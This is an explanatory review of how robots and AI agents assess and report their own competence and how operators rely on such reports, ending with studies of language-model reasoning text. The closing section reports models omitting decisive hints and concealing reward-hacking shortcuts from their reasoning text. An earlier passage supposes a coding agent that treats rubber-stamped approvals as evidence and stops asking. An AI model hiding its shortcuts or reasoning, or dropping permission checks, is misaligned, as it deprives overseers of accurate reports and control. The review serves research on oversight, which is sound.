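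Suppose the robot reaches the goal in 20 moves in 85 of the 100 runs, earning 80 points each time. In the other 15, it drives into a crater on its twentieth move and loses 120 points. Someone also has to set the lowest acceptable reward, $z^*$, which here is zero.

The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which runs exceed the threshold, counting the failed runs as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, with the successful runs counting as zero:

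$$\text{UPM} = 0.85 \times (80 - 0) = 68 \qquad \text{LPM} = 0.15 \times (0 + 120) = 18$$

Israelsen and colleagues convert the two into a score between −1 and 1. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

$$I_O = \frac{\text{UPM} - \text{LPM}}{\text{UPM} + \text{LPM}} = \frac{68 - 18}{68 + 18} \approx 0.58$$

Conlon and colleagues divide this scale into five ranges: "very bad" (below −0.75), "bad" (−0.75 to −0.25), "fair" (−0.25 to 0.25), "good" (0.25 to 0.75) and "very good" (above 0.75). For a score of 0.58, the operator reads, "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

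Israelsen and colleagues' formula is the better one to implement. The formula printed in the 2022 study cannot produce a negative score when the threshold is zero, yet participants in that study received reports of bad confidence.

The solver already calculates an average reward, here 50 points, but that number would mean little to an operator because designers can double every reward without changing what the robot does. An average also hides the difference between a robot that always earns 50 points and one that sometimes ends up in a crater.

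### What "good confidence" leaves out

The label depends on the threshold as well as on the robot's performance. Suppose the operator wants the robot to reach the goal within 30 moves, which means a reward of at least 70. Each successful run now exceeds the threshold by only 10 points, while each crater falls short by 190. The score drops to −0.54 and the label becomes "bad", though the robot still succeeds in 85 runs out of 100. An operator who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether "bad" means that the robot performs poorly or that the threshold is strict.

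The score also combines how often the robot succeeds with how much it gains or loses. A machine that fails in 90 of 100 runs, losing 20 points each time, and gains 680 in each of the other ten would also score 0.58. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe an alternative that just counts the runs on each side of the threshold. It would give the grid robot 0.70 and the other machine −0.80, but it would treat a crater the same as a slightly late arrival.

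More simulated runs won't correct a mistake in the model. If engineers leave mesh fencing out of it, the robot will never hit a mesh fence in simulation. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing forecasts with results, for instance using the Brier score. For $N$ tasks, where $p_i$ is the forecast probability of success and $o_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is:

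$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score measures the robot's forecasts, not its deliveries, so a bad robot with accurate forecasts can score well. Lower scores are better. If the robot forecasts an 85% chance of success every time but succeeds in only 60 of 100 real deliveries, it scores about 0.30. Forecasting 60% every time would have scored 0.24 with the same driving.

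### Whether a report improves the operator's decisions

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarizes an experiment with 255 paid online participants. Each participant supervised a simulated doughnut truck and decided, for each of 40 deliveries, whether to send it out or cancel. A motorcycle gang roamed the roads. Participants received a heavy penalty if they approved a delivery and the gang caught the truck, and a light penalty if they cancelled.

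Participants saw the expected-outcome score, the solver-quality score, both or neither. Seeing these reports strongly improved their total score in the task, raised their stated trust less, and hardly changed their decision times. The group with both reports did best, according to Israelsen and colleagues. But participants made only one decision per delivery, before the truck left, so the experiment doesn't show whether a report would help someone decide when to take over.

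Conlon and colleagues tested that with 155 online participants and the grid robot. The map was dark except for areas near the robot or already explored. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive, switch between the two at any time or abandon the task. Some received informed reports, which came from the simulations, and others received labels chosen at random. Everyone also did some tasks without reports. The robot drove well for some participants and chose half its moves at random for others.

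Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.22, which the researchers call a moderate effect. V was 0.35 for the difference between the good driver and the erratic one.

Participants also abandoned more tasks when they had a report. They started each task with five points and lost all five for failing or three for giving up, so giving up was the better choice once the chance of failure passed 60%. More abandoned tasks could therefore reflect better judgement, but some of the avoided failures may have become abandoned tasks rather than successful trips. The statistical test also left out the random reports, so it doesn't rule out that any report, accurate or not, makes people more careful.

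Stated trust rose slightly with informed reports, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). Good driving raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suspect that people based their answers on the robot's driving, not its reports. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, a later 2022 paper by the same three researchers, does report increased trust in an online navigation study.

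### Following a report without understanding the robot

Conlon and colleagues also measured who did the driving. Their control proportion compares the number of moves by the robot with the number by the participant:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}}$$

It is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant makes 10, it is 0.5.

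Participants took more control when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". The difference was significant for informed reports alone and for all reports combined. Conlon and colleagues noticed that people tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate.

This is good evidence that people read the reports and acted on them, but it doesn't show that they understood the robot. The control proportion is the same whether a participant hands over control because of a random "very good" label or an accurate one. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers would also need to know how well the robot would have driven on that map.

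The finding that operators follow the robot's reports makes the accuracy of those reports more important. A report that overstates the robot's competence can lead an operator to leave the robot alone when she would otherwise have watched it more closely.

### Reports that go out of date

A report made before departure can't account for a barrier that appears ten minutes later. The robot's simulations are too slow to repeat continuously, so *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) uses a quick check to decide when to repeat them.

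Every second, the robot compares its position with the one its model predicted and calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. For a normal distribution, a position one standard deviation from the prediction gives an index of about 0.32, and two standard deviations give about 0.05. When the index falls below a threshold, the robot runs the simulations again, including any obstacles it has since detected. In simulated tests, the check took 0.003 seconds and a full reassessment took 46 seconds on average.

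The researchers then tried the check on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. The index averaged 0.91 when the model included sandbags on the route and 0.60 when it left them out. The index was 0.26 when a cardboard box unexpectedly blocked the way.

In ten demonstration runs, the robot stopped at a box, repeated its simulations and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box, and it then reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The runs show that the parts work together, but the supervisor was the paper's first author, so they don't show how an operator who had not designed the system would interpret a sudden change in reported confidence.

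She might also act on the old report while the new simulations are running. The quick check has already found a problem by then, so a designer could mark the report as out of date immediately.

Other researchers have tested physical robots with participants. Israelsen and colleagues mention a hardware study with findings similar to those of the online experiments, but they give no figures. In *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people did other tasks while working with a ground robot that updated its predictions as it explored. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors, answered its alerts and checked the objects it had detected. These setups are closer to real supervision than the grid game, because the operator has other work to do when a report arrives.

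### Letting the machine choose how much to do alone

A machine can also act on its self-model without first showing it to anyone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) describes a planner that chooses both an action and the level of autonomy for carrying it out, with four levels in the main example.

| Level | What the person does | What the machine can learn from her |
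|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Performs the action herself | Nothing about whether she would approve |
| 1: Verified | Approves or refuses before the machine acts | Approval or refusal |
| 2: Supervised | Watches and can take over | Whether she overrides it |
| 3: Unsupervised | Nothing | Nothing |

An autonomy profile lists the levels that the machine may use for each action in each situation. It might allow the delivery robot to drive unsupervised along an empty pavement but require approval at a road crossing. Basich and colleagues recommend a strict initial profile where a failure would have serious consequences and a looser one elsewhere.

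The human feedback model estimates how the person will respond at each level and how much time and attention her involvement will take. Suppose asking for approval at a crossing takes 10 units of her time. Supervising the crossing takes 4 units for her attention, plus another 40 if she has to take over. If there is a 30% chance that she will override the robot, supervision takes 16 units on average, so the robot should ask first. If the chance falls to 10%, supervision takes only 8 units on average and is the better choice.

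Basich and colleagues define competence as the level with the lowest expected cost. For a situation $s$ and an action $a$:

$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q\big(s,(a,l);\lambda^{H}\big)$$

Here $l$ is a level, $q$ is the expected total cost of acting at that level, and $\lambda^{H}$ is the person's true pattern of responses, which the machine has to estimate from experience.

The machine has no overrides to count at a level it has never used, so it has to try that level to learn how competent it is there. But an experiment at a busy crossing could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore require the machine to get a person's permission before it tries any level outside its current profile.

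### The delivery and driving experiments

Basich and colleagues first simulated a robot delivering packages on a campus. It had to learn from the person's responses alone which crossings had poor visibility and which doors it was allowed to open. The colour of a door meant different things in different buildings. At crossings and doors, the initial profile allowed only manual control or asking for approval.

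When the robot repeated the same delivery, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions on the first trip and performed 42% unsupervised. On trip 25, half its actions were supervised and only 12.5% were unsupervised. By trip 150, it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the person. It needed about 275 responses to learn the best level for almost every situation it could still meet on that route. When the delivery changed each time, it needed about 375.

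In the second simulation, a self-driving car had to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. The car learned the best level for almost 90% of situations from fewer than 60 responses, most of them in the first 20 attempts. It eventually performed the whole manoeuvre unsupervised.

The machine needed few responses to change its behaviour this much. But "best" here means the lowest-cost level given the simulated person's responses, so the figures measure how well the machine learned that pattern, not how safely it would drive. Basich and colleagues left experiments with real people to future work.

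### The operator's mistakes become part of the self-model

Basich and colleagues say their definition measures the competence of the person and machine together, not the machine's underlying ability. If the operator underestimates the robot, it will keep asking for help it doesn't need. Errors in the operator's mental model therefore carry over into the robot's self-model.

Basich and colleagues' proof that the machine eventually finds the right levels assumes that the person responds consistently and that her pattern of responses eventually stabilizes. Even a consistent person can look unpredictable to a machine that lacks a relevant fact. In their example, a robot can push doors open but can't pull them. If the robot can't tell the two kinds apart, an operator who correctly approves only the "push" doors will seem to answer at random. The robot will still settle on a level, but probably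 a lower one than it could handle with better information.

Real people may also correct a machine according to what they already think of it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 participants supervised a robot that picked up and placed objects. They were more likely to withhold necessary corrections when the robot's competence was low and to make unnecessary ones when it was high. Each condition had only ten people, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds, a machine that treats a lack of correction as approval would overestimate its competence when it was performing badly.

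At the unsupervised level, the person gives no feedback. Suppose the delivery robot earns permission to cross a road alone in summer, and its cameras deteriorate over the winter. Nobody is there to override it, so its estimate of the person's responses stays as favourable as before. A designer would need to add another source of evidence, such as the surprise index or occasional supervised crossings.

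### Each level is another mode

An operator has to know which level the robot is using because it determines what she has to do. At the verified level, she can look away from a crossing until a request arrives, but at the supervised level she has to watch, because the robot crosses unless she stops it. If she thinks the robot is at the verified level when it is at the supervised level, which is a case of mode confusion, nobody is watching the road.

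In Basich and colleagues' simulation of a car, this happens within a single manoeuvre. Before entering the oncoming lane, the car must initially get approval or hand over control. Once it is in the lane, waiting for an answer is no longer safe, so it relies on the person to take over if necessary. Her job changes from answering a question to watching for danger.

The permission rule helps, because the machine can't add a level to its profile unless someone agrees. But the rule doesn't require the machine to notify the operator each time it switches between levels already allowed. The operator may have agreed to them weeks ago, or a colleague on another shift may have. The campus robot changed its habits substantially between trips 25 and 150, so an operator who had learned at trip 25 when to expect requests would have been wrong later.

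If the operator could see the current level before each crossing, she would know what to do next. The designer could use a model checker to test the rules for changing the level. The designer could also freeze the profile after a learning period. The robot would then miss some later improvements, but the operator would have a fixed set of rules to learn.

### When a language model states its confidence

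A language model can write that it is "90% sure" that a change to a program will work. Unless designers add a separate calculation, that percentage is more text from the same network that wrote the change, whereas the grid robot's label comes from counting simulated runs and comparing the count with a threshold. The user can't tell from the wording which kind of report she has.

None of the robot studies tested language models, but people in the grid experiment tended to follow labels that contained no information. That is a reason to check a language model's stated confidence before showing it to users.

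One way is to record each stated percentage and whether the change worked. Suppose 70 of every 100 changes work. An agent that always states 90% is overconfident, while one that always states 70% has the right average but doesn't help the user tell which changes to examine. To help her rely on the agent appropriately, the percentages have to be higher for the changes that work than for those that don't.

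Developers could also use the robot's method by having a coding agent attempt the same task 20 times in a copy of the project. If 17 attempts pass the tests, that is evidence for a success rate of about 85%. The tests serve the same purpose as the robot's world model and have the same weakness, since every attempt can pass and still contain a fault the tests don't cover. Israelsen and colleagues note that full outcome predictions are much harder to obtain for systems that act without an explicit model to simulate.

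Users can misunderstand a success rate even when it is accurate, as when someone reads "90%" and is astonished by one failure in ten. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) studies robots that use large neural networks to attempt many different tasks. In its online study, 101 participants were asked, before seeing the robot attempt a task, whether they trusted it to do the task alone, whether they would be surprised if it failed, and whether they had enough information to judge its ability. These questions separate a person's forecast from her general opinion of the robot.

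A coding agent could also use approvals to choose its own level of autonomy. If a user approved every request to delete temporary files, the agent might stop asking about them. But a user interrupted 50 times in a morning may approve requests without reading them. The agent would then count those approvals as evidence of its own competence and stop asking about commands the user had never checked.

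## Showing operators the machine's plans, reasons and uncertainty

A label such as "good confidence" gives the operator a forecast without the reasons for it. When the delivery robot turns off its route, she may also want to know where it is heading, why it did not take the shorter way and its estimated arrival time. Designers can show all this on her screen only if the software stores its reasons in a form that they can turn into words or symbols. Builders of medical expert systems found early on that a program can give advice by following rules without containing the reasons for those rules.

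### What a trace of rules left out

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on infections and their treatment. Its medical knowledge consisted of hundreds of if-then rules, and it asked the doctor for facts until it had enough to apply them. It kept a trace of the rules it used. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was applying, printed in English. The doctor could also type HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion.

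*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient, Mary, lives in a crowded environment. In reply to WHY, it prints a rule for bacterial meningitis, under which crowded living conditions are weak evidence for a particular bacterium. This explains the step accurately, but not why MYCIN established that Mary had meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial. The rule's clauses are in that order because diagnosis goes from general diseases to specific ones, but MYCIN's rule language had no way to express this.

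Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, distinguishes three kinds of explanation, using the example of a car-repair program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. A trace explanation, the only kind MYCIN could give, cites the rule that links a spluttering engine to the filter. A strategic explanation adds that the program checked the fuel system first, out of three systems, because the symptoms pointed there. A deep explanation describes how the clogged filter causes the fault, by stopping petrol from reaching the carburettor.

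### One rule before and after

NEOMYCIN was a reconstruction of MYCIN that could explain its strategy, and was intended for teaching students. Clancey (1983), in *The Advantages of Abstract Control Knowledge in Expert System Design*, illustrates the change with a MYCIN rule about brain surgery. If the patient has had surgery and has had neurosurgery, the program considers a bacterium called diplococcus as a cause of the meningitis. The rule includes the first condition, even though neurosurgery is surgery, so that MYCIN asks about surgery in general first and can skip the neurosurgery question if the answer is no.

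| | MYCIN | NEOMYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fact | Not written down | Neurosurgery is a kind of surgery |
| Strategy | Implied by the order of the conditions | If a general finding is absent, conclude that its subtypes are absent too |
| Diagnostic rule | Surgery and neurosurgery suggest diplococcus | Neurosurgery suggests diplococcus |

The strategy in the right-hand column is a metarule, a rule about how to use other knowledge. It contains no medical terms, so it works equally well for heart surgery or any other finding with subtypes. Another metarule makes the program consider the unexamined subtypes of the current disease. If someone adds a new infection to the list of diseases, NEOMYCIN can investigate it without new instructions. Hasling and colleagues count 74 metarules, grouped into 30 tasks such as testing a hypothesis.

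NEOMYCIN also logs each task it starts, the metarule that started it and the disease or finding involved. It answers WHY by printing the condition that triggered the metarule, and HOW by printing the actions that followed. For example, if asked why it wants to know whether a patient, Mary, has a fever, it replies that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. It can also print the general principle without the details of the case.

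This required changes throughout the program. The explanation had a gap wherever ordinary code, rather than a metarule, still made a decision, so Hasling and colleagues rewrote MYCIN's functions for acquiring data and applying rules as tasks and metarules. New strategies can also require new facts. For NEOMYCIN to check common causes before rare but serious ones, someone would have to sort the causes of every disease into those groups. Clancey accepts that the initial work may not be worthwhile if nobody wants explanations and only the original designers will maintain the program, but he adds that even they may find an ordinary rule base cryptic after a few months.

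NEOMYCIN still could not explain the order of its metarules, such as why it looked at alternatives to a disease before its subtypes. Clancey also considered perceptual skills poor candidates for metarules, because they depend on matching patterns. The delivery robot could have a metarule for preferring quiet roads, but not for recognizing a mesh fence.

Hasling and colleagues give little evidence about users, but they report, without figures, that people in their trials needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate explanations of strategy. Similarly, an operator who doesn't know that the robot has a kerb limit would gain little from learning that it checks kerbs before gradients.

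### Records of reasoning and of design

When Meta-AQUA, the story-understanding program, worked out why an explanation had failed, it stored the reason in a record separate from its trace, according to Cox and Raja. A later program called MIDCA makes the idea more general. Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, define its self-model as

$$\Omega = (S^M, A^M, \omega)$$

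where $S^M$ is the set of possible mental states, $A^M$ is the set of mental actions, such as planning or explaining, and $\omega$ gives the state that should follow each action. A mental state here is a list of seven items, including the current goal, the current plan and any mismatch between what the program expected and what it observed. The trace alternates states and actions:

$$\tau = \langle s_0, \alpha_1, s_1, \alpha_2, \ldots, \alpha_n, s_n \rangle$$

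MIDCA checks the trace against what $\omega$ predicts. For example, the state should contain a plan after planning. In Cox and colleagues' main example, a gardening agent sprays herbicide on invasive plants and kills a native plant beside them. Its model of spraying omits the effect on neighbouring plants, so its explaining step produces no explanation. This violates an expectation, so the program sets itself the goal of learning the missing fact.

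Cox and colleagues specify that this is internal self-diagnosis, not explanation for another agent. A designer adapting it for an operator would have to select what to show. The operator has no use for seven variables after every step, but could use a message that the robot has failed to find a plan.

A trace of one run can't show why engineers built the machine to behave as it does. Clancey's example, which Southwick repeats, is a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. The drug discolours young children's teeth, but MYCIN didn't contain this reason because the rule works just as well without it. Swartout's XPLAIN system addressed this problem by automatically generating the advice program from a description of the field's facts and principles. It recorded which facts and principles had led to each part of the program, and could then use this record to answer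 questions.

Designers could use a language model to turn such records into conversational answers. If an operator asked why the robot had stopped, the software would retrieve the log entry and the relevant design principle, and the language model would only phrase the reply. An engineer could check that reply against both records, which isn't possible in the same way with the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. The software would also have to detect questions that the records don't cover, because the language model might answer those just as fluently.

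### Three levels of transparency

In human-factors research, an agent is transparent if operators can see how it works. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Boyce and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model of what to show them. The model builds on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

| Level | What the operator sees | In the delivery example |
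|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and current actions | Taking the detour along the north pavement |
| 2 | Reasons | The kerb ahead is 12 cm high and the limit is 10 cm |
| 3 | Projections and uncertainty | Arrival 14 minutes late, or later if the pavement is crowded |

Experimenters usually add the levels cumulatively, comparing level 1 alone with levels 1 and 2, and then with all three. A designer would build a display the same way, but this makes the results harder to interpret. If people do best with all three levels, the benefit could come from the projections, the uncertainty or their combination with the reasons.

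### Choosing between recommended plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the transparency levels on people directing a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a backup. Every participant worked through three blocks of eight missions, one block for each level. In each block the agent was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

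A participant who always took the agent's first choice would therefore have been right on five missions out of eight. To do better, she had to accept the good recommendations (correct acceptance) and reject the bad ones (correct rejection). Mercado and colleagues found that performance, trust and perceived usability increased with the level of transparency. Workload and response time did not, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both.

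*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger experiment with a similar task. In 200 missions each, 131 students chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the aid gave each factor. The detailed display also showed how the aid made its calculations and how conditions such as terrain would affect each plan. With the detailed display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster, and reported lower workload and higher trust.

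Participants decide faster with the detailed display, even though it gives them more to read, because it shows part of the effect of the conditions, which those with the basic display have to work out themselves. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also reports that correct decisions took 25% less time with high transparency than with medium, and that average workload ratings fell from 57.6 to 53.0. Trust did not change, so operators can benefit from a display without trusting the machine more.

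Faster decisions alone don't show that participants understood the aid better. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave some participants the information without a recommendation, to separate its effect from that of the advice. More information led to faster decisions and lower workload, but it made decisions more accurate only when a recommendation came with it. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that the information would matter most to people deciding without advice.

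### More agreement without better judgement

An operator's results can improve because she agrees with the machine more often, even if she becomes worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose she receives 100 recommendations, 75 of them right, first with a basic display and then with a detailed one.

| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 75) | 60 | 69 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 25) | 15 | 10 |
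| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 75 | 79 |

With the detailed display, she makes four more correct decisions but accepts 15 bad recommendations instead of 10. The display is an improvement if a bad recommendation makes a parcel late, but it makes things worse if a bad recommendation sends a robot into traffic.

Tatasciore and colleagues report a milder version of this pattern in two of their group's earlier studies, in which transparency made people better at telling right advice from wrong but also more inclined to agree with the advice overall. Most of the improvement came from people accepting right advice more often. The same paper cites a more severe case, an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which participants with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

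One explanation is that people don't examine the reasons closely enough to find the flaw. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by Gegoff's group in which transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid, but not from a highly reliable one. The researchers suspected that participants had stopped checking the reliable aid's reasons. Southwick warned in 1991 that an explanation can make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they need to refute it. He judged an explanation by whether the user could act on the conclusion or reject it.

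Designers of coding agents face the same problem, because an agent that asks to run a command is also recommending it. A fluent explanation for deleting a folder may make the user more likely to approve, whether or not the deletion is safe. A list of the files in the folder that other parts of the program still use would give the user a specific reason to refuse.

### Reasons and confidence have different effects

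Uncertainty is part of level 3, but adding it to an interface did not raise operators' trust any further in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017). This does not necessarily count against the display, because showing uncertainty about a machine's plan gives operators no reason to trust the machine more.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested showing the aid's confidence separately from showing its reasons. For about half their participants, each recommendation was labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and they did not make the detailed display more useful. But when the label was "somewhat" confident, participants rejected more of the aid's wrong advice and also more of its right advice, and they took longer to decide.

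Pilots did something similar in a study by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues summarize. Some of the pilots, who were dealing with ice forming in flight, saw a continuously updated graph of the decision aid's confidence. Those who saw the graph were less likely to over-rely on the aid than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them simply disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, and so rejected good advice as well as bad.

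Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied an aid that gave steering advice in a simulated ship task. They found no benefit from confidence ratings, but better results when they explained the aid in advance. Before their first experiment, they told 72 students that the aid considered the distance between the ships, the size of the detour and the collision regulations. The aid chose the right direction in 28 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. These students followed its advice more often and steered more safely than students in an earlier study, who had followed the advice 71% of the time.

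This comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because the aid itself also changed. The earlier aid ignored the collision regulations, which prefer a right turn, and students often overruled it when it recommended turning left. Pharmer and colleagues made the aid account for the regulations and told participants so. Students may therefore have complied more because the advice fitted what they had already learned. A designer might get the same benefit by changing the machine, as with the autopilots.

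Even so, a reason can help an operator in a way that a confidence rating can't. If the display shows that the robot chose a street because it is usually empty, an operator who knows about today's market can see what the robot has missed, whereas a rating of "somewhat confident" would only prompt her to be more careful.

### Which tasks benefit

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and found 17 that met their criteria. They grouped these by what the operator had to do.

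| Operator's task | Experiments | Results with more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, no change in workload, mixed response times |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Moderate gains in awareness and performance, often with lower workload |
| Watch only | 6 | No clear pattern |

The last group is hard to judge because people who only watch give researchers little performance to measure. The evidence on proposals is more consistent. Three studies found that people were better at accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones, one found no effect, and none found worse decisions.

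Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found transparency has a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 study of people who choose their own level of detail, was planned around a smaller expected improvement in accuracy of 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, based on the same researchers' previous experiments. Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency makes people depend more on automation, which is good only when the automation is right.

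Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used participants who were not experts in the work, typically students or local residents. In a later experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance in collision avoidance but not workload.

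### When the extra display gets in the way

Some of the most useful evidence in the 2022 review comes from Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments with licensed nuclear control room operators. In the first two, the automation's activity appeared next to the pump, valve or other component it was controlling. Operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported lower workload. In the second experiment, spoken messages improved operators' awareness only if they covered why something had failed as well as what had failed. This fairly directly supports showing reasons as well as actions.

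In the third experiment, a single agent ran the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activities. Awareness and workload did not change, but operators detected fewer problems in the plant and checked fewer readings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor both the plant and the agent at once, and that the new displays drew their attention away. Skraaning and Jamieson had changed both the kind of automation and the position of the display, so the experiments can't show which mattered more. Putting information beside the equipment it concerns is still the safer choice. For the delivery robot, that would mean showing the kerb height on the map at the kerb, not in a separate window.

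Extra information can also be too obvious to help. In another experiment from the review, a robot reported that it saw an obstacle and was turning. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve participants' awareness, presumably because they had already worked that out. Elsewhere in the review, people supervising a robot rated their workload higher when it gave them more text, mainly because they rated physical demand higher. The researchers attributed this to the extra reading.

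The amount of information an operator can use also changes during a shift. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie argue that time pressure, unpredictable events and large numbers of objects limit how much a machine can usefully communicate. They propose that the machine switch to a more abstract description when the situation becomes busy. In their example, a software navigator first gives a pilot the exact position of every waypoint. As the number of waypoints grows, it switches to a map of where they are densest, plus the exact position of the next one.

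Scali and Macredie had not yet tested this, and they note that the abstract description loses detail the pilot may need. They propose training pilots on both descriptions beforehand and having the software announce each switch.

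## Reading a language model's reasoning text

Clancey and his colleagues had to rebuild MYCIN before it could explain its strategy. Many language models now write reasoning text before they answer, including plans, doubts and corrections. This text seems to offer the same kind of explanation without the extra work, and looks like a self-model that the operator only has to read.

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a program that fails a test. In its reasoning text, it considers three causes, rules out two and concludes that a date is in the wrong format. The user finds this convincing and approves the change. She assumes that the date format led the agent to make this change, and that she has understood how each step led to the next. Either assumption can be wrong while the other is right.

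### Faithful text and correct reading

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what drives the answer. The coding agent's text would be unfaithful if the agent had copied the change from a comment in the file and never mentioned the comment. A common test adds a hint, such as "Hint: B", to a multiple-choice question. If removing the hint changes the answer, a faithful text would mention the hint. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models left decisive hints out of their reasoning text. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also found unfaithful reasoning text, without planting any hints.

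Training can make a model's reasoning text less faithful. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run in which training acted directly on the reasoning text. The share of the model's shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run with the reasoning text hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before.

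Even a faithful text can mislead a reader who misjudges which parts matter. Everything the model has written so far is part of its input for the next sentence, so a phrase like "let me take this step by step" may change what comes next, even though it looks like padding.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences matter. To find the real dependencies, they deleted one sentence from a reasoning text, left everything else in place and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Suppose $q$ is the question and $T$ is all the reasoning text before the later sentence, which the researchers call the target. The target depends on an earlier sentence $s$ when:

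$$M(q, T \setminus s) \not\approx M(q, T)$$

Here $M$ is the sentence the model writes next, $T \setminus s$ is the text without $s$, and $\not\approx$ means the two results differ in meaning. The researchers never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written it again.

They also turned off random sampling, so that only the deletion could change the result. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and dropped the cases in between. They checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found no wrong judgements.

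One example is a school arithmetic problem. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in total. The target sentence gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres. The participant has to choose which of four earlier sentences, A to D, would change the target sentence if it were missing.

| Sentence | What it does | Does deleting it change the target? |
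|---|---|---|
| A | Opens by noting that James is sprinting | No |
| B | Repeats the numbers from the problem, including the 60 metres | No |
| C | Announces a step-by-step breakdown | Yes |
| D | Proposes to begin with the components | No |

Without C, the model starts discussing what to work out first and doesn't give the length of a sprint at that point. Most readers would probably be tempted by B because it contains the number in the target, but the model can still find that number in the problem itself.

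The researchers recruited 80 people online, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave them all the same 50 questions, each with one correct answer. Participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if the correct sentence were missing. The best scorers earned a bonus.

On average, participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, a difference of about two questions out of 50. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a technical background did no better than others, nor did people who often used AI. Participants typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and those who took longer were no more accurate.

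Agreement between readers did not reliably indicate a correct answer either. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only about 40% of the time. A team that reviews an agent's reasoning text together could therefore agree on a wrong interpretation.

### How far the result reaches

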